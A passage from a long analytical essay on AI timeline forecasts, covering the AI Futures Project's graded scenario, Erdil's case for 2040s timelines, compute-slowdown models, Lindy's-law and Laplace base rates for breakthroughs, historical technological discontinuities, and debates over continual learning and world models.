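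The 65% average combines very different results. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that in the February grading, coding uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift is the measure closest to the milestone, so a forecaster who trusted it most would have expected a much longer wait. Part of the shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction in February and has since exceeded it. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

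When a measure goes from far behind to ahead within a year, the change mainly reflects how poorly forecasters can measure it. The two gradings also used different kinds of estimates, the first based on what AI did for individual engineers and the second on the progress of a whole company. Other predictions were more clearly wrong. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which it has not done. It also predicted that the public would care about AI more than the team's survey shows, although the team suspects it chose a bad survey.

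### How wide the forecasts are

These forecasters are less certain than a median of 2028 or 2030 suggests. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's equivalent years were 2028 and 2165. Their medians were among the earliest of any prominent forecasters, but both left a 10% chance that superintelligence would take well over a century.

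The long tail arises because the model assumes that growth in compute and the number of researchers, now very fast, will slow later. If a milestone needs a little more effective compute than expected, the delay is a few months during the fast period but can be decades after the slowdown. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should on average narrow its uncertainty, but could widen it if progress disappointed, because more of the probability would then fall in the slow period.

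Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought even the August model was overconfident. It gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, mainly because of unknown unknowns, which leaves a 20% chance that even coding will not be fully automated by 2035. Lifland also moved his dates later in August to allow for flaws the team had not yet found, noting that his own guess of 2030 had held up better than the older model's December 2028. The November evidence has since moved his median earlier, but his reason for caution still applies, because the model needed emergency repairs three months after its last update.

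### Erdil's case for the 2040s

The researcher Ege Erdil also extended trends but reached a very different date. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which Epoch AI published in April 2025, Erdil put the median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, around 2045. Remote work here means any job a person can do entirely through a computer, so this milestone is close to the AI Futures Project's, which is an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November the project gave a 35 to 65% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2028.

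Erdil's first argument is based on AI revenue, which is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers have to pay. If AI is to do all remote work, its revenue should end up comparable in scale to remote workers' wages. If recent growth continued, revenue would reach that scale well before 2045, but Erdil expects growth to slow.

Revenue growth had not slowed by the autumn of 2026. Zvi, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. In April the AI Futures Project had said that the company's yearly revenue had grown tenfold into the range of $10 billion. If the world's remote work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, Anthropic alone would need to grow about 150-fold to match it. That would take 2.2 years at tenfold annual growth, 4.6 years if revenue triples each year and 7.2 if it doubles. If Anthropic got there only in 2045, Erdil's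 date, its growth would average about 30% a year from now on. Companies with tens of billions in sales do often grow that slowly. But for Erdil's date to be right on revenue alone, Anthropic, which is now growing several-fold a year, would have to slow to about that rate very soon.

The target could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. AI may cost much less than the people it replaces, in which case revenue at full automation would be lower and the date earlier. Revenue could also pass $10 trillion while many remote jobs still needed people, if AI mostly created new kinds of work. A threefold error shifts the date by about six months at present growth rates, but by four years at 30% annual growth.

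The second argument is about inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained AI. An AI that could do any remote job would still automate little if there were only enough chips to run a few million copies. Suppose the world has chips equivalent to 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors available for this, and replacing 400 million remote workers would take one H100 each. The world would then need 20 times as many chips, or 4.3 doublings. If the stock doubled every ten months, that would take three and a half years. If replacing each worker took a hundred chips, it would take nine years, and longer if chip production slowed. The number of chips per worker is the weakest assumption, because nobody knows how much computing power a competent AI employee would use. Inference compute is therefore a better reason to expect a delay between the first AI that can do remote work and its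 widespread use than to doubt that the first one will come soon.

Erdil's remaining arguments matter most against the AI Futures Model. He doubts that AI alone can cause runaway progress in AI research, because researchers need computers for experiments and data for training as well as ideas. The AI Futures Model also includes computers for experiments, so the disagreement is over how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of them.

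The predicted speed-up from AI labour depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The square-root formula gives a rate of research progress of √(L × K), so if AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful and K stays the same, progress speeds up tenfold. Another formula, which economists use for inputs that cannot replace each other well, gives a rate of 2 / (1/L + 1/K). Under this formula, the rate is 1.98 with 100 times the labour and 2 with unlimited labour. Both formulas give the same answer when labour and compute grow together, which is roughly how AI companies grew until recently, so past data are weak evidence about which is correct.

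METR's assessment of Anthropic is the first strong evidence on this question. Cotra calculated from it that the company's algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as they used to. With constant experiment compute, the second formula caps the speed-up at two, so the strictest form of Erdil's argument is already doubtful if METR is right. But Anthropic's compute for experiments grew over the period, and nobody outside the company knows by how much. A weaker version, in which labour runs into sharply diminishing returns at a speed-up of five or ten instead of two, fits the evidence.

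The two sides disagree less about data than their dates suggest. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks that dropping this assumption would make his forecast a little later, at least where artificial data cannot fully replace real data. Erdil thinks the effect is much larger. Developers can easily generate practice material for code and mathematics, but not for negotiating a contract or running a department. METR found no sign that Anthropic would run short of data within twelve months, but that is little evidence for or against a forecast for 2045.

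### If compute stops growing so fast

Even forecasters who expect very early dates think compute growth will slow. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, they expected slower growth in training compute and researcher numbers, and warned that simply stretching the scenario's dates would not account for this. Epoch AI's 2025 *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the most specific reason for the slowdown in compute.

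A company that wants a slightly larger training run can rent existing chips within weeks or months. A much larger run requires a new data centre, which takes a year or two to build, and beyond that suppliers need new power stations and chip factories, which take even longer. Because no one can be certain that a model ten times larger will pay for itself, a prudent company waits to see what its last investment earned before committing to the next, instead of ordering everything years ahead. As the steps get longer, training runs grow more slowly, even if every step succeeds.

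Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute takes a year and a half, and each later one takes a year longer than the last. Compute then grows 4.6-fold a year during the first step, 2.5-fold during the second and 1.9-fold during the third. The annual growth factor falls by more than half in about four years, without any setback or limit.

Events in 2026 weakened the part of the argument about investment, but not the part about construction time. Anthropic's current rate of revenue gives investors much better grounds for committing money early than they had in 2025, and Halstead's forecast for data-centre spending is higher than it was in December. Power stations still take just as long to build, but more confident companies can start earlier and build several stages at once. The slowdown may therefore come later than Epoch expected but be no milder.

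The economist Parker Whitfill, with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, turned a slowdown into dates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). A simplified version of their reasoning needs three lines. Let H be the time horizon, C training compute and A the quality of algorithms, and write g for the yearly growth rate of each on a logarithmic scale. First, the horizon depends on compute and algorithms together, so

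g_H = γ (g_C + g_A)

where γ says how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better:

g_A ∝ K^λ × A^(−β)

Here K is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly the ideas get harder. Third, over 2019 to 2025 the growth rates were roughly constant. For g_A to stay constant, the rise in K^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), which happens only when g_A = (λ/β) × g_K. If compute for experiments grows as fast as compute for training, then

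g_H = γ (1 + λ/β) × g_C

The horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, horizons eventually take twice as long to double, because the slowdown leads to both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, the paper finds that a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives about seven years later than it would if the trend continued.

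The same proportionality gives a rough estimate of the delay, starting from METR's current 80% horizon of 3.1 hours (May 2026). The table shows when AI would reach a horizon of one month of work if compute growth slowed immediately and stayed slow.

| Growth of compute | If the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months | If it now doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as now | January 2028 | September 2029 |
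| Half as fast | October 2029 | January 2033 |
| A third as fast | July 2031 | June 2036 |

Real slowdowns are gradual, and algorithms would keep benefiting for a while from earlier investment, so these dates are too late for the assumed rates. In the fast column, a month-long horizon arrives before the slowdown can affect it if compute keeps growing at its recent rate until 2028. A slowdown matters far more for milestones many doublings away, and could push some of them into the 2040s.

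The paper's strongest assumption is that only compute improves algorithms. AI can therefore speed up its own development only by attracting more money for chips, which excludes the feedback loop at the centre of the AI Futures Model. This was a reasonable simplification in November 2025, when there was little sign of AI doing much research, but a year later it fits the evidence badly. In the paper's model, only faster growth in compute can produce a lasting acceleration, yet METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

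Adding research labour, L, to the second line gives g_A = (λ g_K + μ g_L) / β, where μ measures how much labour helps. L now includes AI, and the two sides disagree about the second term. If μ is large and AI labour keeps multiplying, software progress can continue through a compute slowdown. If μ is small, algorithmic progress slows too, and dates like Erdil's become much easier to defend. AI labour also runs on chips, so a compute slowdown would eventually hold back g_L as well, unless each new model did more research with the same compute.

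## What the record of past breakthroughs suggests

The models in the previous section treat algorithmic progress as a steady flow that researchers and computers produce. None of them predicts when somebody will invent a method as important as the transformer. The most direct evidence is the dates of comparable past inventions, and there have been very few.

### The Lindy estimate

In 2026 Scott Alexander used those dates in Astral Codex Ten to answer people who think that large language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a "new paradigm", and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. He accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument and asked how long a new paradigm would take. He applied Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected a method of equal importance in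 about nine more years, and an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in about sixteen.

The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. Let a be the number of years since the last one and T the length of the whole gap, which nobody knows yet. The share of the gap that has already passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Waiting more than t further years means that T is greater than a + t, and so that a/T is less than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

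P(waiting more than t years) = a / (a + t)

The median wait equals the age a, because the chance that the wait is over reaches one half when t equals a. It reaches 25% after a/3 years, which is three years for the transformer and about five for deep learning. Alexander gives the same two figures. The table adds reasoning models and the chance that the wait lasts beyond 2040, which is 14 years away.

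| Last comparable breakthrough | Years ago | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance of waiting past 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 2027 | 2028 | 13% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 39% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 53% |

Alexander's main point, based on the 25% column, is that someone who is sure AGI needs another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer should still give that breakthrough about a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. That seems right, although building AGI with the new method would take further work.

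Another version of Lindy's law gives much earlier dates. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, applies the law to the average remaining life, while Alexander's version uses the median. If the average remaining wait always equals the age, the chance of waiting more than t years is the square of the formula above. For the transformer, the chance of waiting past 2040 then falls from 39% to 15%, and the median wait falls from nine years to less than four. In Alexander's version, the average wait is infinite because a few of the possible waits are extremely long. His version is better justified here because it needs only the assumption that today is a random moment, but that assumption can also be disputed.

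The same formula is known as Gott's rule, after J. Richard Gott, who used it in 1993 to predict with 95% confidence that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would keep publishing for another 3.15 to 4,800 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that anyone could give such a wide range without any analysis, and that the real test is how much probability the rule gives to very long durations. Gott was 46 in 1993, and the rule gave him a one in three chance of living past 139. It fails for people because we know roughly how long they live.

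Nobody knows the usual gap between AI breakthroughs very well. Still, the rule gives an 11% chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear before 2100, which seems too high for a field with so many researchers and so much money.

### Which breakthroughs count

The chance of waiting past 2040 for the next breakthrough depends more on where the count starts than on anything else in the calculation. It is four times as high if the count starts from deep learning as from reasoning models. It rises to 81% if the count starts from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that Alexander dates to 1967.

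One way to choose is to measure how large each advance was. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the compute that different methods need to predict text equally well. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, and extrapolated the results to larger models. At about 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest, they estimate that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The next largest gain, about 3.7-fold, came from training on more text relative to the size of the model. The smaller refinements they tested, such as better optimisers and ways of keeping the numbers in a network stable, together gave less than a tenfold gain.

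Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the first stage of training. By this measure, no advance since 2017 has matched the transformer, and the nine-year count fits the question best. But the measure leaves out a lot. It barely counts human feedback, which changes how a model uses what it has learned rather than how efficiently it learns. Reasoning also made possible most of the progress on long tasks since 2024, so there is a decent case for counting it as a breakthrough if what matters is what AI can do.

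Research on model design since the transformer supports the same conclusion. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They add that design work was probably most valuable for making very large training runs possible, which their small models could not show.

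Whether an old forecast has failed also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, a reply to the AI research post *The Plan - 2022 Update*, had expected the next transformer-level shift at around that time. The writer thought the shift was already slightly late, dismissed the new image generators as too narrow, and planned to expect a much longer wait if another year or two passed without one. Nothing has displaced the transformer in the four years since. The forecast was nearly right if reasoning models count as the shift, since that would date it to 2024; otherwise it was wrong, and the writer should have moved to later dates.

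Under Lindy's law, every year without a breakthrough moves the median date for the next one two years later, one because the year has passed and one because the expected wait has grown by a year. In 2022, when the transformer was five years old, the median was 2027. The median is now 2035.

### A constant rate, and Davidson's priors

A forecaster can instead estimate how often breakthroughs happen and assume a constant rate. Ryan Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He judged that breakthroughs large enough to push AI above its trend come more like every ten years than every couple of years, at least for automating software engineering. At a constant rate of one every ten years, the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−t/10). The median wait is then seven years, to about 2033, and the chance of waiting beyond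 2040 is 25%. Alexander's list has three landmarks in the 14 years after 2010, or about one every five years. At that rate, the chance of waiting beyond 2040 is 6%.

Greenblatt used the low rate of breakthroughs to argue that AI would probably stay near its trend, which implied 50% time horizons of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. In METR's November tests, the best models had time horizons of about a working week. Progress went well above the trend without any publicly known method on the scale of the transformer, so predicting when the next such breakthrough will come is not enough to predict when progress will next speed up.

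Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied similar reasoning to AGI itself. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much work went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. What chance should this person give AGI by 2036? The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which is a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and considers every value of that chance equally likely at the start. After N failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of 16 more failures is

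65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82

or, once most of the terms cancel, 65/82... that is, close to 80%, leaving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

This is Lindy's law in another form. Substituting a = 64 and t = 16 into a/(a + t) also gives 80%. The two rules therefore share a weakness that Davidson identified in Laplace's version, which gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. That is absurd for AGI in 1956. Similarly, one year after the transformer appeared, Lindy's law gave even odds of another equally important method within a year. This weakness most affects the 13% figure for reasoning models, which are only two years old.

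To fix this, Davidson chose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/X, by judgement. In the simplest case, this adds X − 1 years to the age in the formula. Davidson set X between 100 and 1,000 by asking how often serious scientific fields achieve ambitious goals, and how often a technology transforms work and society. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%.

The same correction works for breakthroughs. Suppose that, before looking at the record, a forecaster would have expected a method like the transformer to take about ten years. X is then 10, and each age in the table grows by nine years. The chance of waiting past 2040 becomes 44% counting from reasoning models, 56% from the transformer and 64% from deep learning. The starting point now matters much less, but the results depend heavily on the ten-year figure, which is a guess.

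Davidson's 2021 calculation deliberately ignored what AI could do. After weighing several versions, Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These numbers look far too low in late 2026, when a newer toy model of Davidson's was among those that forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Base rates like this are most useful when there is little other evidence, which is still the case for the next breakthrough on the scale of the transformer but no longer for AGI.

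The calculations so far concern the *next* breakthrough, but a jump in capability after 2040 could also come from a later one. If breakthroughs come at a constant but unknown rate, the assumption behind Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one in any given decade is 1 − a/(a + 10). For 2041 to 2050 that is 38% counting from deep learning, 53% from the transformer and 83% from reasoning models. Greenblatt's rate gives 63%. Counting small advances makes a long wait for the next breakthrough unlikely, but it also makes another one in the 2040s more likely. All four estimates depend on people or machines still making AI discoveries at roughly today's rate, which might not hold if AI has already found most of the good ideas by then.

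### Harder ideas and more researchers

Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, which should make each breakthrough take more work than the last. Alexander argues that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems are beginning to contribute to the research. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next breakthrough.

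In one version of the calculation, Davidson accounted for both effects by defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research to date. Each trial then takes more work than the one before, but a growing field completes trials faster. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Defining trials by increases in the compute of the largest AI systems instead raises it to 15%.

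Suppose, for illustration, that a breakthrough takes on average three doublings of the total research ever done. If the total doubles every three years, the wait is nine years, and if AI labour makes it double every year, the wait is three. But if the total had been doubling every three years and annual research then stopped growing, the next three doublings would take about 4, 9 and 17 years, or 30 altogether. Alexander's upper bound therefore holds only while research effort keeps growing fast. It could fail in the 2030s if money or chips run short and AI labour does not make up the difference.

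Redwood Research gives another reason for a falling rate. In a large field, many small contributions average out into a smooth trend, so a single discovery has to be bigger to stand out. This argument is weaker if a few discoveries are worth far more than all the rest, and Gundlach and colleagues found something like that. In their reconstruction, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithms improve through long periods of refinement and rare changes of design.

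### Could the transformer have come earlier?

Counting years or researchers is a sensible way to forecast a breakthrough only if time or researchers are what a breakthrough needs. The transformer may have needed compute as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. To match the LSTM, it needed about an eighth of the compute in very small runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, about a 29th in somewhat larger runs, and about a 77th in runs at the scale of 2017.

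The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Extending that trend back from the 1.3 × 10²² operations that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023 gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a typical notable model of 2012, though the largest runs were already much bigger. A transformer trained at that typical size would have had about an eightfold advantage, and less without the refinements researchers added after 2017. Somebody who tried a crude version at that size might have seen an ordinary improvement, or none, and moved on. Gundlach and colleagues also allow for methods that do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones.

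An eightfold saving is still useful, would have been larger in a bigger run, and doesn't include the transformer's speed on parallel chips. Researchers in 2012 could have written down the formula for attention, but it is harder to know whether they would have recognised its importance. The answer depends on extrapolating from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning how to scale up transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The reconstruction explains a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that a handful of methods that work better at scale explain much of the measured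 gain.

If large runs are necessary to recognise the best methods, a slowdown in compute would delay discoveries as well as their use, which favours later dates for the next breakthrough. But the next important method may already have been published and have looked mediocre in the small experiments its inventors could afford. A leading laboratory can now repeat a 2017-sized training run thousands of times for the price of one large model, so any method whose advantage shows at that scale should be found quickly. A method whose advantage shows only at the scale of today's largest models would be much more expensive to find, because each test would cost about as much as a new flagship model.

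### From invention to effect

Alexander doubts that scaling up the next breakthrough will take the five years that separated the transformer from ChatGPT, because the necessary data centres now exist. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model as large as a human brain.

The data centres would certainly help, but developers also spent the five years learning how to use them. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 underestimated how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, and other researchers corrected this only in 2022. Patel and Han write that as models grow, the signals used for training tend to explode or vanish, memory tends to run out, and runs tend to become too slow to finish. Developers would have to solve some of these problems again for a design other than the transformer,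 but the use of human feedback would probably carry over.

Reasoning models spread much faster, and nearly every leading company had one within about a year of OpenAI's first release in 2024. But they are transformers with a different kind of training, so companies could keep their chips, software and most of what they knew about scaling. Redwood Research expects even large breakthroughs to take effect gradually, while developers work out how to use them and collect the new kinds of data they need. A replacement for the transformer seems more likely to need one to three years to take effect than five, and the shorter end is more plausible if AI agents do much of the engineering.

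The gap between a breakthrough's invention and its effect changes the dates only modestly. With a five-year gap, the next breakthrough would take effect after 2040 if it were invented after 2035, which has a 50% chance, counting from the transformer. The chance of it taking effect after 2040 falls to 43% with a two-year gap and 39% with no gap. The gap matters more for the speed of the change. If companies can scale up a new method in one year instead of five, the same gain in ability arrives five times as fast, and people outside the labs are much more likely to experience it as a jump.

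### How rare sudden jumps have been

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) searches for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

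Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, an average of about 0.001 per trend per year, or a 1% chance for any one trend in a given decade. Even that is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Two of the trends were about AI, and neither showed a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. One followed the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet started the boom in deep learning. The image-recognition result is weak, since the earlier trend covered only two years of competition results.

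The study's bar is very high for AI, however. The length of the tasks that AI can complete now grows about tenfold a year, so even the study's lowest threshold, ten years of progress in one jump, would require a ten-billion-fold leap. A model that made four years of progress in one year would be astonishing but would still not appear in the study. The study is good evidence against AI going from assistant to superintelligence overnight, but it provides little evidence about whether that could happen over two or three years.

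New technologies more often changed the rate of progress. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before one aircraft in 1956 and by 129 after it. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts began to rise about fourteen times as fast after a discovery in 1987. In Western Europe, the number of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, a small change by comparison, though it took about a year.

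The large jumps had varied causes. Nuclear weapons depended on an enormous investment and on a physical process that no earlier explosive had used. They raised explosive power per unit of weight several thousandfold, after it had risen about fourfold in the previous thousand years. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a jump only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

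The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the most useful comparison for AI. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft had improved steadily since 1903 but could not fly far enough to cross until 1919. They then crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared all at once in the record for crossing speed. An AI running a project would likewise need several abilities together. If AI kept improving at most of them but lacked one until the 2040s, gaining that one could produce a similar jump without an invention on the scale of the transformer.

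## Technical arguments about what current systems lack

Some researchers think AI, like aircraft before 1919, is improving steadily but lacks one important ability. They disagree about which one, but the usual candidates are continual learning, a working model of the physical world, learning from few examples, and judgement or invention that goes beyond the training data. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and they may have had any of these in mind.

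### Who thinks something is missing

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, expects AGI within a few years, even though he says current systems lack several abilities. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years away (2028 or 2029) in October. In April he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems. Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, from May, reports that he moved his date earlier because he had grown more confident that the industry has found the right technical path. He therefore seems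 to expect researchers to fill the gaps by adding to current systems.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and left Meta in late 2025, thinks the industry is wrong to build on language models, though he would keep deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In the spring he called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). Investors have given his new company, AMI Labs, more than $1 billion to pursue a different approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with other methods, such as programs that follow explicit rules.

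Ilya Sutskever helped lead the work on AlexNet, the GPT models and o1, and left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article, summarises his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data and computing power would still bring progress, but not leaps like those of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research.

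By July 2026 Sutskever was talking about scaling again. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI and agreed to supply chips that should give it about ten times its previous computing power, and that Sutskever said the company had research worth scaling. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) and other outlets reported that a first model might be close. One commentator also passed on an unverified rumour that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning. SSI does not appear to have released a model since. If SSI does have such a method, the next important breakthrough may already have happened without outsiders knowing.

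### Continual learning and memory

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so new information about a client or an unfamiliar codebase has to go into its context (the text it can process at one time) or into files it can look up later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning broadly, as lasting changes that experience makes to an agent's parameters, to the records and software around the model, or to both.

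*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes can still help a great deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with a memory that stored whether its attempts had succeeded and how people had corrected them. Without any change to its parameters, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single try with this memory as when it could only search a fixed set of documents. The agent also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had failed before. The other 62 may have needed a new skill, which is harder to write down than a correction.

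Changing the parameters during use is more difficult. The same parameters store everything the model knows, so adjusting them for new material can destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Vetcha (2026) warns that current ways of updating language models carry this risk. Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that earlier learning makes them worse at learning anything new. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, though, researchers can often restore a forgotten skill fairly easily by retraining only a network's output layers, which suggests that much of the earlier knowledge is still there.

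Making a model larger does not by itself solve the problem, because its parameters are still fixed during use. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing a model's context. Experiments in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) suggest that managing context and updating parameters could support each other, because reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

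Forecasts depend heavily on how soon AI systems gain the continual learning they now lack. Patel gives this lack as his first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading laboratories do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, by contrast, that methods for updating parameters are closer to working than people assume.

### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks better notes will never be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes information, such as a customer's address, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the job of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert's brain has changed over those twenty years.

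Byrnes's main argument concerns systems that learn by imitation, such as language models trained to predict text. Suppose a program teaches itself the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds, adjusting its parameters as it goes, while a transformer learns to predict its every move. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters. The transformer may now play like the program at any stage it has observed. To keep improving as the program would, it would have to work out, with its own parameters fixed, what the program's network would become after many more updates. An ideal learner that could consider every possible computer program would discover the learning program and run it. A transformer can represent only what it can calculate by passing text through its layers, and he thinks that falls far short of what the ideal learner could do.

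He uses a thought experiment to extend the argument to notes. In it, developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training text, then put a textbook on the subject into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbook. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and because each layer of a network builds on the ones below, only a limited number of such steps fit into one pass. For every new word, the model starts again from the bottom layer with the same parameters, so the textbook is still unfamiliar to it.

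A commenter named Alex replied that a model can write down what it has understood. The top layers choose a word and the bottom layers read it on the next pass, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more sequential steps than a single pass. Alex added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that the model's reasoning is only more text, and that the textbook already contains good explanations.

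Each word a model writes carries little information back to its bottom layer. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible words, each choice carries at most about 17 bits, while the layer that made the choice works with thousands of numbers. But a 1,000-word explanation can carry about 2,000 bytes, which might be plenty for one idea. The disagreement is therefore about whether models can write explanations that could teach them a new subject, which nobody had tested when Byrnes wrote.

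Byrnes makes a good case that imitation alone will not produce a system that learns as people do. But this gap may matter less for ordinary work than it seems, and Byrnes himself offers one reason. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. The best models METR has tested have since reached tasks that take people about a working week. If those tasks also need only new combinations of familiar ideas, time horizons could keep growing for years without continual learning. The weakness would then appear mainly in long projects that depend on facts and habits particular to one organisation.

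### World models

LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, a system that predicts the state of the world after a given action. An agent with a good world model could plan by comparing possible actions before taking any of them. According to Smith (2025), AMI Labs aims to build systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan.

Training on more text might not produce a world model. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody can list every possible next second of video, and most of the detail in it, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant, so a world model has to learn what to ignore. In the summer of 2026, LeCun said that language models were essentially useless on signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He sees this as the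 reason there are still no household robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

Coding agents mostly do not need a world model, because they can run a program, look at the result and undo the change. Agents cannot do that on a building site or in a negotiation. But an agent that manages office projects mainly has to predict how people will react, and people have written a great deal about that. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for robots than for desk work, and many definitions of AGI cover only desk work.

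### Learning from few examples

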